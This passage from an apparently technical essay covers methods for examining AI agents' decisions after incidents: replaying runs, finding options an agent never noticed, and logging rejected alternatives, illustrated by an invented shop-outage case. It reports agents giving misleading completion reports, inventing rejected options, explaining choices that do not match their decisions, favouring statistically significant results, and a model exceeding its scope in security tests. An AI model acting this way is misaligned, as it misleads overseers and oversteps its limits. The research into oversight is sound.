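How close the samples come to the original run depends on where the engineer cuts the text. If the cut comes before the model's reasoning, each sample contains new reasoning, and a rollback may result from reasoning the agent never did that night. If the engineer keeps the original reasoning and samples only the tool call, a rollback in the samples was still possible after everything the agent had written. This is closer to the actual decision, though some hosted models don't let customers keep the reasoning. Even then, a sampled rollback doesn't show that the agent considered one, since a language model gives at least a little probability to almost any continuation.

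The sampled actions don't show whether the agent usually overlooks or rejects a rollback, but the reasoning in the samples can help. If 60 samples mention a rollback and 6 carry one out, the agent probably rejects it most of the time. If only 7 mention it, the agent probably overlooks it most of the time. These counts are approximate because written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model considers.

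If the original run's reasoning is lost, such counts also give a rough estimate of how likely it was to mention a given option. An agent that mentions a rollback in 60% of samples from the same point probably had about a 60% chance of mentioning it that night. If the reasoning survives, it is better evidence than the estimate.

A sampled action may also be impossible to carry out. For example, the model can generate a call to roll back the release even if the agent's account has no permission to do so. The engineer can check whether the call would have worked by running it in the restored copy, provided the copy has the same permissions and database format as the original.

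### Replaying runs that went well

All these methods were developed mainly to explain or repair failures. Someone who takes the Safety-II view would want to replay successful runs too, and most of the necessary techniques already exist.

Such a study would first have to identify which successes were reliable. Canale and Soulis replayed 65 successful runs from the first irreversible step, and only 41 succeeded again at least four times out of five. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful tasks from the beginning, three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A study of adaptation should keep the unreliable successes, because those are the runs in which a particular action, or luck, is most likely to have determined the outcome.

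At each decision point, the researchers could then reverse the comparison in ReplayRCA:

benefit = success rate after the agent's own action − success rate after one of its alternatives

Replaying the agent's original action gives a fresh result to compare with those of the alternatives. The alternatives should be sampled from the agent, because an analyst might suggest actions it would never take. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read the test file at turn 3 and went on to fix a numerical bug. In a branch from the same point, the agent read the documentation instead, did not find the right tolerance, and failed. As the paper warns, a single pair of runs does not establish that reading the test file caused the success.

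NASA's researchers could not make this comparison and had to rely on other flights. With an agent, researchers can continue a run from a sample in which the agent did not make a particular correction. The agent may make the correction a few steps later, as the models in *Thought Branches* returned to ideas that the researchers had removed. Researchers could count how many times they have to remove the correction before the agent stops making it. This count would measure how dependable the adaptation is, which is fairly close to what resilience engineers mean by resilience.

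To test whether the agent adapts to conditions, the engineer needs to compare its behavior under different ones. The engineer could lower the memory reading from 97% to 50%, in both the status report and the copied system, and sample again. If restarts fall from 84 in 100 to 30, the agent was responding largely to the full memory. If they stay at about 84, the agent probably restarts out of habit, whatever the memory reading.

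Trade-offs require more than one measure of success. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) comes closest to a template. Its researchers saved the environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each permitted type of action in a separate copy, which gave 3,115 results. For each they recorded whether the task succeeded, what the interaction cost and whether a critical error occurred, then combined the three into a single score:

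y = success − λ × cost − η × critical error

The researchers chose the weights λ and η, so a study of trade-offs should also report the three results separately. They ran each action only once, which is enough to look for patterns across many decisions but not to explain any single decision.

For the restart, invented results from 50 continuations of each action might look like this:

| Action | Typical time until checkout worked | Runs in which it failed again by 06:00 | Runs that lost the price correction |
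|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 1 minute | 31 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Roll back | 10 minutes | 2 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

With these results, the engineer could say that, compared with a rollback, the restart saved nine minutes and kept the price correction but carried a much higher risk of another failure. The results don't show whether the agent took any of this into account.

Running the continuations would take the most compute. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 90% and 70%, researchers need about 60 continuations of each action. They could run fewer by concentrating on points where the samples disagree, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* does, or by starting with a few and adding more where needed. *RESCUE* begins with 4 continuations from each saved state and increases the number to 16 only where the result is close to the threshold. For comparison, Canale and Soulis ran 6,258 continuations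 in their whole study, including development, and used 822 million input tokens.

Replay could also provide the comparison missing from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which a Claude model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Researchers could restore each of those nine runs to the step before the model went out of scope, continue it repeatedly from there, and count how many continuations stay within scope. They would have to simulate the internet, because they cannot return the real organisations that the model affected to their earlier state. The model might behave differently if it recognised the simulation.

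## How can options that the agent never noticed be found?

An option that the model never generates won't appear in the agent's actions, its written reasoning or any further samples, so the analyst has to build the feasible set, *F*, without relying on the agent.

In the restart example, a rollback would have removed an urgent correction to the shop's prices. Suppose the agent could have copied the corrected prices, rolled back the release and re-entered them. This would have removed the suspect release and kept the correction, but none of the engineer's 100 samples includes this option. The engineer might still find it by examining what the shop's systems allowed, searching the logs of other runs, or giving the problem to someone else.

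### Describing limits instead of paths

Rasmussen's group at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark developed cognitive work analysis in the 1960s and 1970s, and Kim Vicente published an influential account of it in 1999. The method describes constraints, which are limits on what actions are possible or acceptable (Naikar 2011, *Cognitive Work Analysis*). Within those limits, workers can act in many ways, including some that no procedure prescribes and no analyst has seen.

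The group first studied reactor equipment and found that accidents still happened when the hardware was extremely reliable. It then examined 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents, and the errors arose in unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated. In nearly all cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system. A record of what they did would not have included the better course they could have taken.

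Two of the method's five parts are especially useful here. Work domain analysis covers a system's purposes and resources, and strategies analysis covers the different ways of carrying out an activity. The engineer could begin with the shop's purposes (customers can pay, prices are right, no order disappears), then ask which parts of the system serve each purpose and what limits the agent's ability to change them.

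| Limit | What the engineer checks | Finding (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Everything the agent could call | Restart, roll back, raise the memory limit, slow incoming requests, read and edit prices, page an engineer |
| Permissions | What the agent's account allowed at 02:14 | All of these except raising the memory limit |
| Time | How long each action takes while customers cannot pay | One minute to restart, ten to roll back, about 20 for a person to respond |
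| Reversibility | What each action destroys, and whether anything can restore it | A rollback removes the price correction, but the agent could have saved the prices and entered them again |

The last row contains the missing option. It can be found without thinking of the whole plan at once, by noticing that one tool can restore what another destroys. Strategies analysis would then add other combinations, such as restarting immediately and rolling back an hour later, or slowing incoming requests while looking for the cause.

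The engineer should mark unacceptable actions separately from impossible ones. If an agent could have skipped the payment checks to save memory, that option belongs in *F*, even though a norm prohibited it.

For an agent with a shell, the engineer has to list kinds of action instead of individual commands. Naikar also describes the method as difficult to learn and to perform well. It has mainly been used to design displays, teams and training, not to investigate single decisions.

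### Treating absent events as impossible

Process mining, which builds models of an organisation's procedures from its computer logs, has a similar gap because the logs record what happened but rarely what could not have happened. *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events* (Goedertier, Martens and colleagues, 2009) fills the gap by generating negative events, which are entries that mark an activity as impossible at a given point.

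One of their examples is an invented log of people applying for driving licences:

- **Car:** apply, car classes, insurance, theory exam, car exam, result
- **Motorbike:** apply, motorbike classes, theory exam, insurance, motorbike exam, result

The algorithm first merges identical sequences. Then, at each position in each sequence, it takes every activity that did not happen there and checks whether that activity followed the same history in another sequence. If it did not, the algorithm records a negative event. Insurance and the theory exam can come in either order, so the algorithm treats both orders as the same history. Negative events can greatly outnumber real ones, so a final setting determines what share of them to keep.

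After applying, the car applicant took car classes. The other sequence shows that motorbike classes were also possible at that point, so the algorithm records no negative event for them. It records a negative event for the car exam, because nobody in the log took an exam straight after applying. When the car applicant takes the car exam, the algorithm marks the motorbike exam as impossible, because the only person who took that exam had a different history.

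The number of past steps that must match is adjustable. If the algorithm matched only the previous step, both applicants would appear to be in the same position before their practical exams, and it would wrongly treat each as able to take the other's exam. A longer window avoids this mistake, but fewer sequences then match, so the algorithm classifies more activities as impossible.

All this depends on the completeness assumption that behaviour missing from the log cannot occur. Goedertier and colleagues make the assumption explicit and let users weaken it, because few logs are complete. Even five steps that can come in any order have 120 possible sequences, or 14,520 if the process can go through them once or twice.

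The assumption is wrong for unnoticed options. If no agent has ever saved the prices before a rollback, the algorithm will mark that step as impossible.

The engineer can still use the method by testing each negative event in a restored copy of the shop. If an action marked as impossible works there, it was feasible, and the agents either overlooked it or always rejected it. The actions the algorithm does not mark are useful too. If another run rolled back a release after the same history, a rollback was probably possible here, unless the permissions or the database had changed.

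The engineer should also expand the list of activities to include every tool the agents had. Otherwise, a tool that no agent has ever called would not appear even as a negative event.

### Asking another worker

The engineer could give the same situation to a colleague, to a different model, or to the same model with a different prompt or different tools. If any of them proposes an option that the agent never generated, and it works in the restored copy, the agent may not have noticed it. This method won't find options that they all overlook too.

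Suppose two workers overlook an option in shares p₁ and p₂ of incidents. The share in which both overlook it is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their oversights. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this equation to pairs of models that accept the same false claim. If each worker overlooks the option 30% of the time and their oversights are unrelated, both will overlook it 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, the figure is 16.6%. With 0.26, their result for models from different families, it is 14.5%.

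Choosing a model from another family therefore does little to reduce shared errors. In tests that probed the internal activity of 15 open models, it lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one type of probe, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

### Blind spots that models share

Other studies have also found that models give similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

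An agent has to think of its own options, so open-ended tasks are a closer comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models. Most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) scored how similar in meaning two answers to the same question were, across 23 open models and 13 languages. Answers from two different people averaged 0.657, those from two different models 0.750, and repeated answers from one model 0.857. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than people did. The other eight all included very small models that often wrote incoherent text.

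Similarity between pairs of agents does not determine how often a whole group will overlook an option. Suppose three agents each miss an option in half of all incidents, and every pair misses it together in a quarter. All three might miss it together in a quarter of incidents or never, since both are consistent with the pairwise figures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and measures joint failure directly. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard calculation from pairwise figures. That is only 17 problems, and faulty answer keys may explain some of them. On science questions that were not multiple choice, every model failed on the same 12.7%.

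Comparing more agents doesn't reveal an option that all of them overlook. For example, an operator might collect traces from 50 agents built on five models and find that none saved the prices. That would be only weak evidence that saving them was impossible or a bad idea, since all five models may have learned the same routine for a service that runs out of memory.

Human operators are more likely to differ because they have had different experiences. One who once lost a price list in a rollback would probably think of saving the prices first. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) describes human knowledge as partitioned, with each person holding a small and unusual part of the total, whereas a model draws on one combined store. The researchers asked 99 people for ten fitness products each and sorted the ideas by purpose, the need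 they met and type of product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations, while those from 99 separate GPT-4o sessions covered 89. People's first ideas were already more varied. In groups of ten, they covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

People have shared blind spots too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-warning program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

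Many of those failures had the same cause. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. The mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in different programming languages. Comparing only programs that shared the mistake would not expose it, but comparing all 48 would, because 27 of them never failed.

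### What widens the range

Running the same agent again is the weakest way to find new options. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated runs scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving them the same arguments. Changing the sampling settings has limited effect. Jiang and colleagues used settings designed to increase variety, and 81% of the answer pairs they compared still had a similarity above 0.7.

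Switching models helps more. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, combined several programs by majority vote and compared the improvement with what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Voting achieved 43% to 44% of that possible improvement overall, but less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt or the programming language.

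However, a majority vote is the wrong way to look for unnoticed options, because it discards an idea that only one worker had. In the test of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That last figure is weak evidence for pooling every suggestion, because if each question had four possible answers, 15 random guessers would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The engineer should collect all the suggestions and test whether each one works.

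Some prompts considerably widen the range of ideas a model produces. When Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session a randomly chosen ordinary persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the ideas covered 208 combinations, as many as people's ideas did. With personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs, they covered only 164. A persona tended to keep a session on one theme, but this happened less when the model was asked to draft short titles, revise them to be more different from each other, and then expand them. With both techniques, the model's ideas were more varied than people's.

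*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that using a separate session for each idea sharply reduced variety, probably because each session began with the same obvious idea. More eccentric personas did not reliably increase variety. For the restart, these results suggest asking for a long list in each session and giving the sessions ordinary roles, such as an accountant or a warehouse manager. An accountant might well think of the prices first. But a fitness idea adds variety just by differing from the others, while an option for the shop also has to work.

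Comparing agents from different companies may reveal fewer unnoticed options than the number of agents suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, found that the choices developers made themselves stayed diverse, while those they delegated to a model converged on common defaults. An operator who lets the agent decide how to respond to a memory alert has delegated that choice, so agents from different companies may respond in the same way.

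### Gaps in the analyst's own list

One objection to all these methods is that the analyst's list of options will also be incomplete, and that knowing how the incident ended will influence what goes on it. How much this matters depends on the claim. An analyst can show that the agent overlooked a feasible option by finding just one, with good evidence that the agent did not consider it. But claiming that the agent chose the best available option, or that it had no other feasible option, requires a list that leaves out nothing important.

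Two people working separately can estimate how many options are missing from their lists. Suppose one lists 12 options, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. Biologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same calculation gives 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 options, of which the two people have found 14. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If the two people have the same training, or if language models write both lists, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

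To limit hindsight, the engineer can give colleagues the agent's inputs up to 02:14:20 and ask them to list the agent's options before telling them what happened next. Including nights when a restart worked well would keep them from assuming that something went wrong. The final list should record who proposed each option and when, so that nobody mistakes the engineer's ideas for the agent's.

### Available or discoverable?

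An option was available if the agent could have carried it out. It was discoverable if the agent could also have found it in time, using the information and tools it had. In the accidents Rasmussen's group studied, a workable response was nearly always available, but workers often lacked the information they needed to find it.

Saving the prices before a rollback was available at 02:14:20. Whether it was discoverable depends on where the relevant information was:

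| Location of the information | Was the option discoverable? |
|---|---|
| In the model's input, for example in the descriptions of the rollback and price tools | Yes |
| In the release notes, one tool call away | Yes, if something gave the agent a reason to open them and there was time |
| In a colleague's memory, or in a document the agent could not open | No, unless the agent had time to ask someone |

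The engineer can test this by cutting off the stored conversation just before the restart and asking the same model several times to list its options, without naming any. If saving the prices appears on some of the lists, the model could find the option from the information it had, and an instruction to list options before acting might fix the problem. If it appears only after the engineer adds the release notes to the input, the agent was missing information. If this model never finds it but other models do from the same input, the information was sufficient and the model is the limitation.

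In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, so they knew exactly which option was available. They then measured how often the agent came across the solution and how often it opened or used it. On a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. On a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, the open model gpt-oss-120b read a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.54% of runs but called the command in 0.53%.

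Information can therefore be in an agent's input without affecting what the agent does. Engländer and colleagues found that the reasoning budget and the available tools both made a difference. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it came across when its reasoning budget was low and 46% when it was high. On a set of programming tasks, agents were about twice as likely to use the solution when they had only a command line as when they also had a file-editing tool. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with the editing tool start using it before examining their surroundings. An operator looking for unnoticed options could therefore try removing a familiar tool as well as adding new ones.

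Engländer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a lack of curiosity, but some agents may have recognised the solution and left it alone because using it seemed like cheating. An operator could avoid this ambiguity by planting a legitimate option. In a copy of the shop's systems, the operator could add a line to the release notes explaining how to keep a price correction during a rollback, then count the runs in which the agent opens the notes, those in which it mentions the line in its reasoning, and those in which it keeps the correction.

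## What is gained when agents record the options they reject?

An operator could have an agent record the options it rejects as it works, so that nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. Designers have asked each other to do this for more than fifty years. They have found that such records can be useful, but that people rarely keep them up.

### Design records kept by people

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems in "Issues as Elements of Information Systems" (1970). They intended them for planning and public policy, and software teams later adopted the method. The record contains issues (questions to settle), positions (possible answers), and arguments for or against each position. A rejected answer stays in the record beside the arguments against it.

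In "Questions, Options, and Criteria" (1991), Allan MacLean and colleagues added the criteria by which designers judge the options. In one example, designers must decide whether a window's scroll bar should always be visible or appear only when needed. A permanent bar is easier to use, but a hidden one saves screen space, and recording both criteria lets a reader see the trade-off. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) argues that judging an AI agent's choice likewise requires identifying the alternatives and the criterion for choosing between them.

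In the older method, Kunz and Rittel wanted to capture a discussion as it happened, and so to record the consideration set. In the newer one, MacLean and colleagues had designers construct a set of options alongside the design, aiming to cover a useful part of the feasible set rather than to record what anyone had thought. That set may therefore include an option that occurred to the designers only while they were writing.

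Software teams today are more likely to keep architecture decision records, which are short text files stored with the code. Michael Nygard's 2011 template has headings for the title, status, context, decision and consequences, but none for rejected options. Some later templates added a heading for them.

Some evidence, most of it old, suggests that such records are worth keeping. K. C. Burgess Yakemovic and Jeff Conklin (1990) described a project at the computer company NCR that kept an issue-based record. Reviewing it exposed design errors, and they estimated that finding these early saved several times the cost of the record. Laurent Karsenty (1996) studied designers who had to understand somebody else's system. About half of their questions were about the reasons for the design. The written rationale answered 41% of those, and its writers had not foreseen most of what later readers would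 ask.

Writing a decision record also takes work, and most of the benefit goes to someone other than the writer. Dhar, Kakran and colleagues (2025), in *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs*, still blame manual effort and poor tools for the limited use of these records.

A language model can write such a record in seconds, but the record is harder to trust. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and Shahin (2025) had five models write the rationale for 100 architecture problems that human experts had already discussed. The models produced 63% to 72% of the experts' arguments, but only about 27% of what the models wrote matched anything the experts had said. The rest may have been good arguments, but there was no basis for attributing them to the experts.

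### Silent choices and the Atlas tree

The most detailed study of rejected options in agents' work is *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. It began with interviews of 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents almost every day, on runs that lasted from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 found it hard to reconstruct what their agents had chosen and why. One had seen an agent drop promising hypotheses without giving a reason. Another discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000. Participants said they delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions made sense.

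Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a system that draws a run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and each node is one turn of the agent's work. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. A ruled-out branch includes the reason for closing it, while a deferred one remains open.

In a test of Atlas, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on questions from their own work, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat log and a file viewer. On average, the 28 runs took 84 minutes and contained 22.2 deferred and 6.2 ruled-out options. The median rating for decision transparency, on a seven-point scale, was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Eight of the researchers treated the unused branches as a source of ideas for their next experiment.

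The ordinary log contained the same deferred and ruled-out options, so the improvement came from how Atlas presented them. The experiment therefore did not compare runs with and without recorded alternatives. A typical agent's log has fewer alternatives, and the benefit of adding them could be larger or smaller than the benefit of drawing the tree.

The results are also subjective, because Suh and colleagues measured whether people felt they understood a run, not whether they found more mistakes. Participants had about 20 minutes per review, and Atlas gave them several new ways to view papers and results as well as the tree. When six people used Atlas more freely for a week, one learned from the tree that an agent had failed to get the intended dataset, although the chat summary had suggested the experiment ran successfully. Two others looked for the reasoning behind a branch and could not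 find it.

The tree might not have revealed the sample of 20 either. Atlas asks its agent about research directions and hypotheses, and a sample size typed into a program is neither. An agent that did not regard it as a choice would have had no alternative to report.

### How the alternatives get into the tree

One participant liked seeing "something that the agent thought about doing but didn't do". The instructions in the appendix to *Atlas* make it less certain that the agent had considered all such options.

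The agent writes the alternatives during the run. It works in cycles of five phases, and in the Direct phase it chooses what to focus on next. It is instructed to start the decision block with what it selected, then list alternatives that are still open as "Deferred" and those it has actually rejected as "Ruled out", with reasons. It should write two or three deferred lines unless only one path is plausible. It should also write two or three in Reflect, the last phase of each cycle.

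An average run had 15.9 turns, or about three cycles. With two phases per cycle and two or three lines per phase, a run that long would produce between 13 and 19 deferred options, most of the 22.2 in the average run. The research goals also came with a rule to generate four hypotheses per cycle, test the best two and note what was excluded, so two hypotheses went untested in each cycle, however good they were. The averages measure how much the agent wrote when asked, and cannot be used to estimate how many options it would have weighed otherwise.

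Some deferred options later get a kind of confirmation. If an experiment fails for technical reasons, the agent's instructions suggest trying a path that it deferred earlier. When the agent does so and the path works, an analyst knows that the option was feasible and that the agent had considered it earlier.

### Reasons that point to evidence

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a stricter format, the Agent Execution Record. At each step, the agent records what it intended, observed and concluded. The agent's final verdict includes an `alternatives_rejected` field, where each entry gives a rejected explanation, the reason for rejecting it and the step that ruled it out.

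In their example, an agent at a cloud provider investigates why customers cannot reach a database. It concludes that one machine ran out of memory. It rejects a network failure on the grounds that all the machines were reachable, and cites step 1 as evidence. But in step 1 the agent only looked up the database's name and received three addresses, which does not show that anything at those addresses would respond. Step 2, which returned a status for each machine, would have been better evidence. A reader would probably have accepted the agent's reason if it had not cited a step, but the citation lets anyone look up step 1 and see that the reason does not follow.

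The agent could also cite a check that it never made. To catch this, Vispute and Kadam use separate programs to log tool calls, shell commands and file changes, then compare the logs with the agent's account. Wang and colleagues found that few logging systems combine information from inside and outside the agent in this way. The comparison can confirm that a check took place, but not that its result led the agent to reject anything. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that agents may rationalise or fill the fields with plausible but empty text, and had no results yet on how often this happens.

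Other tools work without the agent's cooperation. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary logs to reconstruct which tool calls used the results of earlier ones, and draws the connections as a graph. The agent cannot embellish this graph, but the graph contains only actions the agent took. Combining graphs from several runs shows where the runs diverged, but the only alternatives this reveals are actions the agent took in other runs.

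### Options invented for the record

An agent that must list two rejected options can always think of two, whether or not they played any part in its choice.

There seems to be no direct test of how often agents falsely claim to have considered and rejected options. The closest evidence comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), in which agents had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A list of rejected options also makes work look thorough, so agents probably misreport those too.

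Recording options as the agent rejects them should at least be better than asking it to list them at the end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with their logs in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. The further the work had departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. If agents describe their own actions this incompletely, we should have little confidence in a closing list of actions they did not take.

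Even an entry written just before the action may come after the agent has made its choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases use a model's internal activity, before it had written any reasoning, to predict whether it would call a tool.

The engineer should also test the agent's recorded reason for rejecting a rollback, as they should any explanation it gives afterwards. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed facts in a scenario and compared models' decisions with their explanations. When a probability increased, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Some other changes substantially affected decisions but did not appear in the explanations.

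An operator could check for invented options in two ways. First, they could set up a copy of the shop in which a restart is plainly the only possible action. An honest agent would then record no rejected options, or would describe the others as unavailable. If the agent still reports that it weighed a rollback and preferred the restart, it is making up an option to fill the form. Second, the operator could remove the instruction to record rejected options and sample the same decision 100 times. If a rollback never appears in the model's reasoning, the instruction probably produced the rollback entry in the original record.

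### Whether the instruction changes the choice

Recording may also change what the agent does. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer a housing survey as residents. The models gave either a choice alone, a choice followed by a reason, or a reason followed by a choice.

| Model | Choices that differed when the reason came first | Choices that differed when the reason came afterwards |
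|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 1.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.7% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.6% | Almost none |

Each answer depended partly on chance, so a few would have differed anyway, but chance cannot easily explain the gap between the two columns for Gemma. These are small models answering survey questions. An agent that already writes pages of reasoning may be less affected by one more request.

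The length of the explanation can also matter. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of choices between risky options, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the choices of an ideally rational decision-maker, but asking for full mathematical reasoning often moved them away again. *DelegationBench* (2026) put the same 48 questions about whether to act or ask first into five equivalent formats. The share of cases where the model chose to act varied across formats by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by 52.5 points for gpt-oss-20b. An operator would have to measure the effect for the particular agent.

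Listing the options before choosing can influence the agent's choice, but a list written afterwards may be a justification for what the agent has already done. Atlas has its agent name the selected option first. This reduces the list's influence on the choice but makes the list less trustworthy, although the agent may have compared the options in earlier reasoning.

If recording options changes what an agent chooses, how much that matters depends on how the record is used. If the agent keeps records every night it works, they describe the agent the shop actually runs, and listing options first may even improve it. The change is a problem when an engineer turns recording on to explain what the agent did last week without it. It is also a problem when an operator records only during tests, because the agent may then choose differently in service than it did in the tests it passed.

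The engineer can measure the effect by resampling the decision at 02:14:20 with and without the instruction. They would need about 140 samples of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in restarts from 84% to 70%.

### A minimal record for the restart

A useful record can be short. This one, invented like the rest of the example, covers the moment before the restart.

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
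|---|---|---|
| Options | Restart (chosen), roll back release 4.12, page an engineer | Agent |
| Reasons for rejection | Rollback: takes ten minutes and removes the price correction. Engineer: takes about 20 minutes to respond | Agent |
| State known at the time | 38% of requests failing, memory 97% full, release at 01:32, first error at 01:50. No source in this run for the three reasons above | Program that runs the agent, with links to earlier steps |
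| Snapshot | Stored conversation, model version and settings, permissions, saved copy of the shop's systems | Program that runs the agent |

The agent supplies only information available from no other source. The surrounding program fills in the rest from its own logs, including the evidence the agent had, so the agent cannot misreport that evidence.

The state field makes the reasons more informative. Before the restart, the agent had called only `get_status` and `read_log`, and neither result gave the length of a rollback or mentioned the price correction. The agent may have read about both in its instructions, or it may have guessed. An engineer who finds that it guessed could give it a way to look up rollback times, and would not have seen the need for this from the bare trace.

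The options field should accept "none". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing rejected alternatives "when the system represented them", which removes the pressure to invent alternatives. A quota like the one in Atlas creates that pressure. It may be reasonable when researchers want ideas for further work, but it makes the record worse evidence about a particular decision.

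Existing records lack the snapshot more often than any other part. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) looked for five elements in studies of trading agents: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to the intention behind it, the model's version and configuration, and any human intervention. None of the studies recorded all five, and only a few re-ran an agent on identical inputs.

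A snapshot has to include the conversation history as well as the files. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that chose which chemical compounds to test for heart risks. Hardware faults corrupted the scores it relied on and changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the faulty file after the agent had read it corrected none of them, because the wrong scores were still in its conversation history. Restoring the agent to its state before it read the file and supplying correct scores corrected all 39.

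Even a careful record of this kind would not mention saving the prices before a rollback, because the agent never thought of it.

### Which decisions justify the cost

Recording rejected options takes the agent little effort, but somebody has to store the snapshots and read the records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that recording every fragment of output produces thousands of events with no clear decision among them.

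Atlas has a rule that could serve as a filter. Its agent normally works without interrupting anyone, but it must raise a decision with the user if nobody planned for it, a reasonable person could choose differently, and the choice has real consequences. The run then pauses briefly, and a default agreed in advance applies if the user does not reply.

In the restart trace, the agent's calls to read the status and the log fail this test because they took little effort and changed nothing. The restart passes, and so does the last model call, at 02:15:44, when the agent reported that checkout worked again. By ending its work there, the agent left a suspect release in place for the rest of the night. In the trace this looks like the end of the run, so a reader could easily miss that it was also a choice not to investigate further.

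The agent should not be alone in deciding what needs a record, because it will leave out choices it does not recognise as choices, such as the sample of 20. The program that runs the agent can require a record before particular tool calls, including any that restart a service, delete data or spend money. For data analysis, the program could require one whenever the agent sets a sample size, excludes data or selects a measure.

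When an agent makes a choice after seeing the results, the record should include the results of the options it did not use, so that readers do not have to trust the agent's account. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) studied agents that analysed employment data and had to decide, for example, whether to count all employees or only full-time ones. They chose a given option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it produced the most statistically significant result. An agent could defend any of these options in a sentence, so a written reason would reveal little. The study instead re-ran the analysis with the options that the agent had not used.

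The person approving a decision may not consider the alternatives even when the agent lists them. One researcher interviewed for *Atlas* accepted the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out the options with reasons. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Everything but the Software* (2026), 50 analysts worked with an agent that had a randomly assigned preference on each of four choices. The analysts' decisions matched the agent's preference 86% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately made the preferences strong, so the figure may be lower in ordinary use. Anthropic suggests asking experts for their own view first. The shop could do this by showing the on-call engineer the status report and the options, and revealing the agent's preference only after the engineer has chosen.
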